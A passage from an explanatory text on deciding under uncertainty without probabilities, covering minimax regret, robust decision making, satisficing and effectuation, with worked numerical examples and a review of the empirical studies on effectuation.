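| Plan | Few buyers | Some buyers | Many buyers | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
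|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large plant | −4 (7) | 4 (0) | 12 (0) | −4 | 7 |
| Small plant | −2 (5) | 3 (1) | 8 (4) | −2 | 5 |
| Ordinary glue | 3 (0) | 2 (2) | 1 (11) | 1 | 11 |

The chemist would build the small plant if she used minimax regret, make ordinary glue if she looked only at the worst payoff, and build the large plant if she gave the three responses equal probabilities. She can't decide which of these rules to use just from the fact that she doesn't know the probabilities.

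Now suppose she can't make ordinary glue. If there are few buyers, the best she can do is −2, so the large plant's regret in that column falls from 7 to 2, which is now its largest regret. The small plant's largest regret is now 4, in the last column. The large plant is therefore better when these are the only two options, but the small plant is better when ordinary glue is also available, even though she wouldn't choose ordinary glue.

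A new option changes what the chemist stands to miss, so it can reasonably affect her choice if she wants to avoid regret itself. This is a poor defence of the rule if she only wants the glue to succeed, because the option to make ordinary glue gives her no information about how many people will buy the peelable kind. Letting new options affect the choice in this way also makes the rule easy to exploit, since a partner who wanted the small plant could get it by proposing something that neither of them would choose.

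The rule needs no probabilities, but it still requires a complete table. Each column must give the outcome of every plan, so each column is a whole response map. The rule doesn't protect against a response the decision-maker is unaware of, and it gives a far-fetched column as much influence as a likely one.

### One plan, many models

A planner who can't decide between several models of the world's response can test her plans in all of them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed this idea into *robust decision making*, described in their book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a few candidate plans under many combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, revise the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well over the whole range, even if it isn't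 the best under any single forecast.

The lone seller could use a small version of this method before her first sale. Suppose she thinks each unit may lower the price by anything from 0.025 to 0.15. The table shows how much she gains or loses compared with selling nothing:

| Units sold | Slope 0.025 | Slope 0.05 | Slope 0.075 | Slope 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | 67.5 | 45 | 22.5 | −45 |
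| 60 | 90 | 0 | −90 | −360 |

Selling 20 units never leaves the seller worse off than selling nothing, but selling 30 does if the slope is above 0.1. Selling 30 is better than selling 20 only if the slope is below 0.06, in which case the price for 20 units would be above 8.80. A robust plan is therefore to bring 20 units at first and switch to 30 if the price stays above 8.80.

This works without a probability for each slope, but she can easily assume probabilities without noticing. If she counts the models in which a plan wins, she treats every model as equally likely. Thirty units beat 20 in two of the four models. If she added two models with gentler slopes, 30 units would win in four of six, although she would have learned nothing about the market. She could instead ask only under what conditions each plan fails, but she would then have to judge how seriously to take those conditions.

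All four models also assume that the price falls in a straight line and that the line doesn't move. If customers start holding off until the weeks when she floods the market, all four will be wrong, and she couldn't have found this out by trying more slopes.

### Good enough

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often can't do calculations like these. They *satisfice* "because they have not the wits to maximize", a phrase quoted in *Rationality, institutions, and explanation* (Langlois, 1985). A satisficer sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. Simon allowed the level to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

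Suppose the seller wants a total of at least 740. She tries 20 units, gets exactly 740 and stops looking. She never discovers that 30 units would give her 745, which is only 5 more. If she had aimed for 700, she would have been content to sell nothing. Had she aimed for 750, she would have searched forever unless she lowered her aim.

A satisficer only needs to recognise a good result, so it can do without a response map. This can be an advantage over maximising with a bad model. The bus company made a profit of 25 with all ten buses running, but it cut its service because it misjudged how passengers would respond. If it had been satisfied with a profit of 20, it would have left the service alone.

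Satisficing can work badly when a good result today has bad consequences later. A fishing village that aims for 8 a year will be satisfied with a heavy catch worth 10, and will then earn 2 a year from a depleted bay. Satisficing also works badly when a single trial can be fatal, because the agent may not survive to try the next option.

*Bounded Rationality and Behavioralism* (1990) raises a different objection. In many models of satisficing, the agent is like a thermostat, following a rule of thumb that the theorist has simply assumed. The rule, rather than her situation, then explains her behaviour. This mainly challenges satisficing as an explanation of what people do, but it also matters to anyone seeking advice, because a seller who doesn't know what the market can offer has little basis for choosing between 700, 740 and 750.

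### Making the market

Someone founding a firm may have no market to study, and what she does may help to create one. Saras Sarasvathy proposed a theory of how experienced founders deal with this in 2001. She called it *effectuation* and contrasted it with "causal" reasoning, in which a person sets a goal and then looks for the best means of reaching it. An effectual founder begins with her means and asks what she could do with them. (This use of "causal" has nothing to do with causal decision theory.)

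The chemist, for instance, has a laboratory, a glue that peels off cleanly and a friend who owns a bookshop. She might offer the friend some sticky bookmarks instead of estimating world demand for weak glue. If the shop orders a hundred, she has a customer and a partner. If readers use them to leave notes for one another, she can start selling notepaper, a product she hadn't planned. Perry, Chandler and Markova (2012), in *Entrepreneurial Effectuation*, list five parts of this approach: starting from means, risking only an affordable loss, forming partnerships, making use of surprises, and trying to control the future instead of predicting it.

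Sarasvathy (2006), in *The Affordable Loss Principle*, tells founders to begin by deciding how much they are willing to lose. If the chemist can afford to lose 6, she may spend 5 on bookmarks but not 20 on a factory, even if she expects the factory to bring in 40. She needs to know her budget and her costs, but not any probabilities. The principle allows every project that costs less than 6, including hopeless ones, so she needs another rule to choose among them, which in practice is often satisficing. The principle also counts only what the chemist and her partners put in. If the glue poisons its users, the loss may be far greater than 6, and it will fall on people who never agreed to it.

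According to *What is Effectuation?*, an introduction by the theory's supporters, a founder who can control what happens doesn't need to forecast it. This is partly right. Once the bookshop has signed an order, the chemist no longer has to guess whether it will buy. But to get the order, she had to expect that her friend would respond well to an offer. She still relies on a response map, but it covers a few people she knows instead of a whole market. The approach is less promising when the response depends on people she can't bargain with, such as a large rival or a regulator.

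### What founders do, and whether it works

Dew, Read and colleagues (2009), in *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making*, tested whether experienced founders think this way. They asked 27 expert founders and 37 business students to think aloud while planning a firm to sell an imaginary computer game about starting a business. The founders came from lists of outstanding American entrepreneurs, and each had started at least three firms, with an average of seven. Both groups received the same survey figures on who might buy the game and what they would pay.

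Fifteen of the founders said they didn't believe the figures, compared with two of the students (the paper's results table gives 14 and 3). Twenty-four founders brought up costs or the money available a total of 108 times, while 16 students did so a total of 27 times. About 55% of the founders and 10% of the students mentioned partnerships. References to gut feeling or intuition were rare in both groups, so the founders weren't simply trusting their instincts.

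The differences are large, but they don't show that founders succeed because they think effectually. The founders were on average 27 years older than the students, whose courses had trained them to use market research. Dew and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The task also contained no surprises, so it couldn't test how people use them. More importantly, everyone in the expert group had succeeded, so the study left out founders who ignored market research, relied on their friends and failed. *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2018) later compared expert founders with expert managers. This is fairer than a comparison with students, but it also leaves out the failed founders.

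Read, Song and Smit (2009), in *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance*, looked instead at results, combining data on 9,897 new ventures from 48 studies in a single journal, the *Journal of Business Venturing*. Three of the principles had a positive and statistically significant relation to performance: starting from means, forming partnerships and making use of surprises. The relation for affordable loss was slightly negative and not significant.

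As Perry and colleagues point out, probably none of the original studies set out to measure effectuation, so Read and colleagues had to relabel the studies' variables. For example, they treated founders' knowledge and contacts as measures of "means". But both would also help a founder who wrote a detailed plan and followed it. The finding that ventures do better when their founders have more means is therefore weak evidence that founders should start from their means instead of from a goal. Even knowledge irrelevant to starting a venture was positively related to performance, which suggests that some of these variables measured general ability.

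Later evidence is a little more favourable. Martina (2019) cites studies that link affordable loss to better venture performance and to more efficient research in highly innovative projects. Chen, Liu and Chen (2021), in *The effectiveness of effectuation*, combined many studies and found a generally positive effect on firms' performance, which was stronger in high-tech industries, in emerging countries and among older firms. Sarasvathy expected effectuation to work best under great uncertainty, which fits the result for high-tech industries. She also expected founders to rely on it most at the start and to plan more as their market became predictable, so the result for older firms fits her theory less well.

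Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015) argued in *Effectuation as Ineffectual?* that effectuation had received too little testing and critical analysis, and assessed it against criteria for good theories. Sarasvathy and three co-authors answered in *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper* (2016) that this was a positivist critique of a pragmatist theory. Roughly, they thought their critics had treated effectuation as a set of predictions about observable facts, when it belongs to a tradition that judges ideas by their use in practice. Arend and his co-authors replied in *Effectuation Not Being Pragmatic* that their criteria apply to any theory that claims to be scientific, including pragmatist ones.

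The critics are more convincing on this point. A pragmatist should care at least as much as anyone whether founders who follow the advice do better than those who don't. The best test would randomly assign similar founders to learn one method or the other, then track all of them, including those whose firms close.

### Expected utility in disguise?

Defenders of expected utility can reply that these rules don't replace it. On this view, a satisficer is maximising once we count the time and effort of thinking and searching, and someone who seems to decide without probabilities has probabilistic beliefs she hasn't stated.

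Suppose the farmer decides to lease her field, and each neighbour's offer is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100. Asking a neighbour takes time and trouble that she values at 1. If her best offer so far is r, asking one more neighbour improves it by (100 − r)²/100 on average. This equals 1 when r is 90, so her best policy is to accept the first offer of at least 90, which looks exactly like satisficing.

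Langlois, who attributes this argument to William Baumol and Richard Quandt, accepts that it works against Simon's version of satisficing. Simon often writes as though every problem has a well-defined best answer and people merely lack the computing power to find it. If so, computing power is one more scarce resource to use well. But the farmer could work out the figure of 90 only because she knew the range of offers and how likely each was. Someone without this knowledge might also hold out for 90, and an observer could describe her as maximising, but the description wouldn't have helped her choose the figure.

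The claim about hidden beliefs can be false even as a description. The chemist's small plant is an example, if we take the payoffs as utilities. If she built the large plant with probability 0.65 and made ordinary glue with probability 0.35, her expected utilities in the three columns would be −1.55, 3.3 and 8.15. The small plant gives −2, 3 and 8, which is lower in every column. So whatever probabilities she assigns to the columns, either the large plant or ordinary glue has a higher expected utility than the small plant, and no hidden belief about buyers can explain why she would choose it.

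A defender can save the claim by making regret part of the outcome. Suppose the chemist's disutility is the square of her regret, and she assigns probabilities of 0.6 to few buyers, 0 to some and 0.4 to many. Her expected disutility is then 29.4 for the large plant, 21.4 for the small one and 48.4 for ordinary glue, so building the small plant maximises her expected utility. But this drops the condition that her utility for each outcome stays the same whichever other options are open. With enough freedom of this kind, expected utility can fit almost any choice.

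The *regress argument* has a stronger conclusion, that an agent could not settle everything by maximising even if she wanted to. Suppose the chemist wonders whether another day of market research is worth the cost. To find out, she must estimate what the day might reveal, which takes an hour. She could also ask whether the estimate is worth an hour, and whether that question is worth her time. Working out the best amount of deliberation takes more deliberation, and she would have to work out the best amount of that too, and so on.

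Langlois reports a related argument, from Sidney Winter and Israel Kirzner, about where decision problems come from. To maximise, an agent needs a framework of ends and available means. If she chose this framework by maximising, she must have used a wider framework, which also had to come from somewhere. At some point she has a framework that she didn't choose by maximising. The chemist reached this point when it occurred to her that a glue that peels off might be useful.

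The regress argument shows that at least one of the agent's decisions, usually the decision to stop thinking, must rest on something other than a calculation of its expected utility, such as habit, a deadline or a rule of thumb. It doesn't show that an agent who stops thinking is irrational. Langlois distinguishes acting against logic from acting on incomplete evidence, and only the first is irrational. The regress also needn't take forever, since the total time is finite if each question takes a tenth as long as the one before.

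A defender of expected utility can accept this and reply that the theory is a standard for judging decisions, however they were made. There may be a best amount of research for the chemist to do even if she can't calculate it. This reply is fair when someone can eventually compare the results of different choices. A farmer who leases out a field every year can look back and see whether holding out for 90 has paid. But the chemist can launch the first peelable glue only once, so she will never see how many people would have bought it after another day of research.
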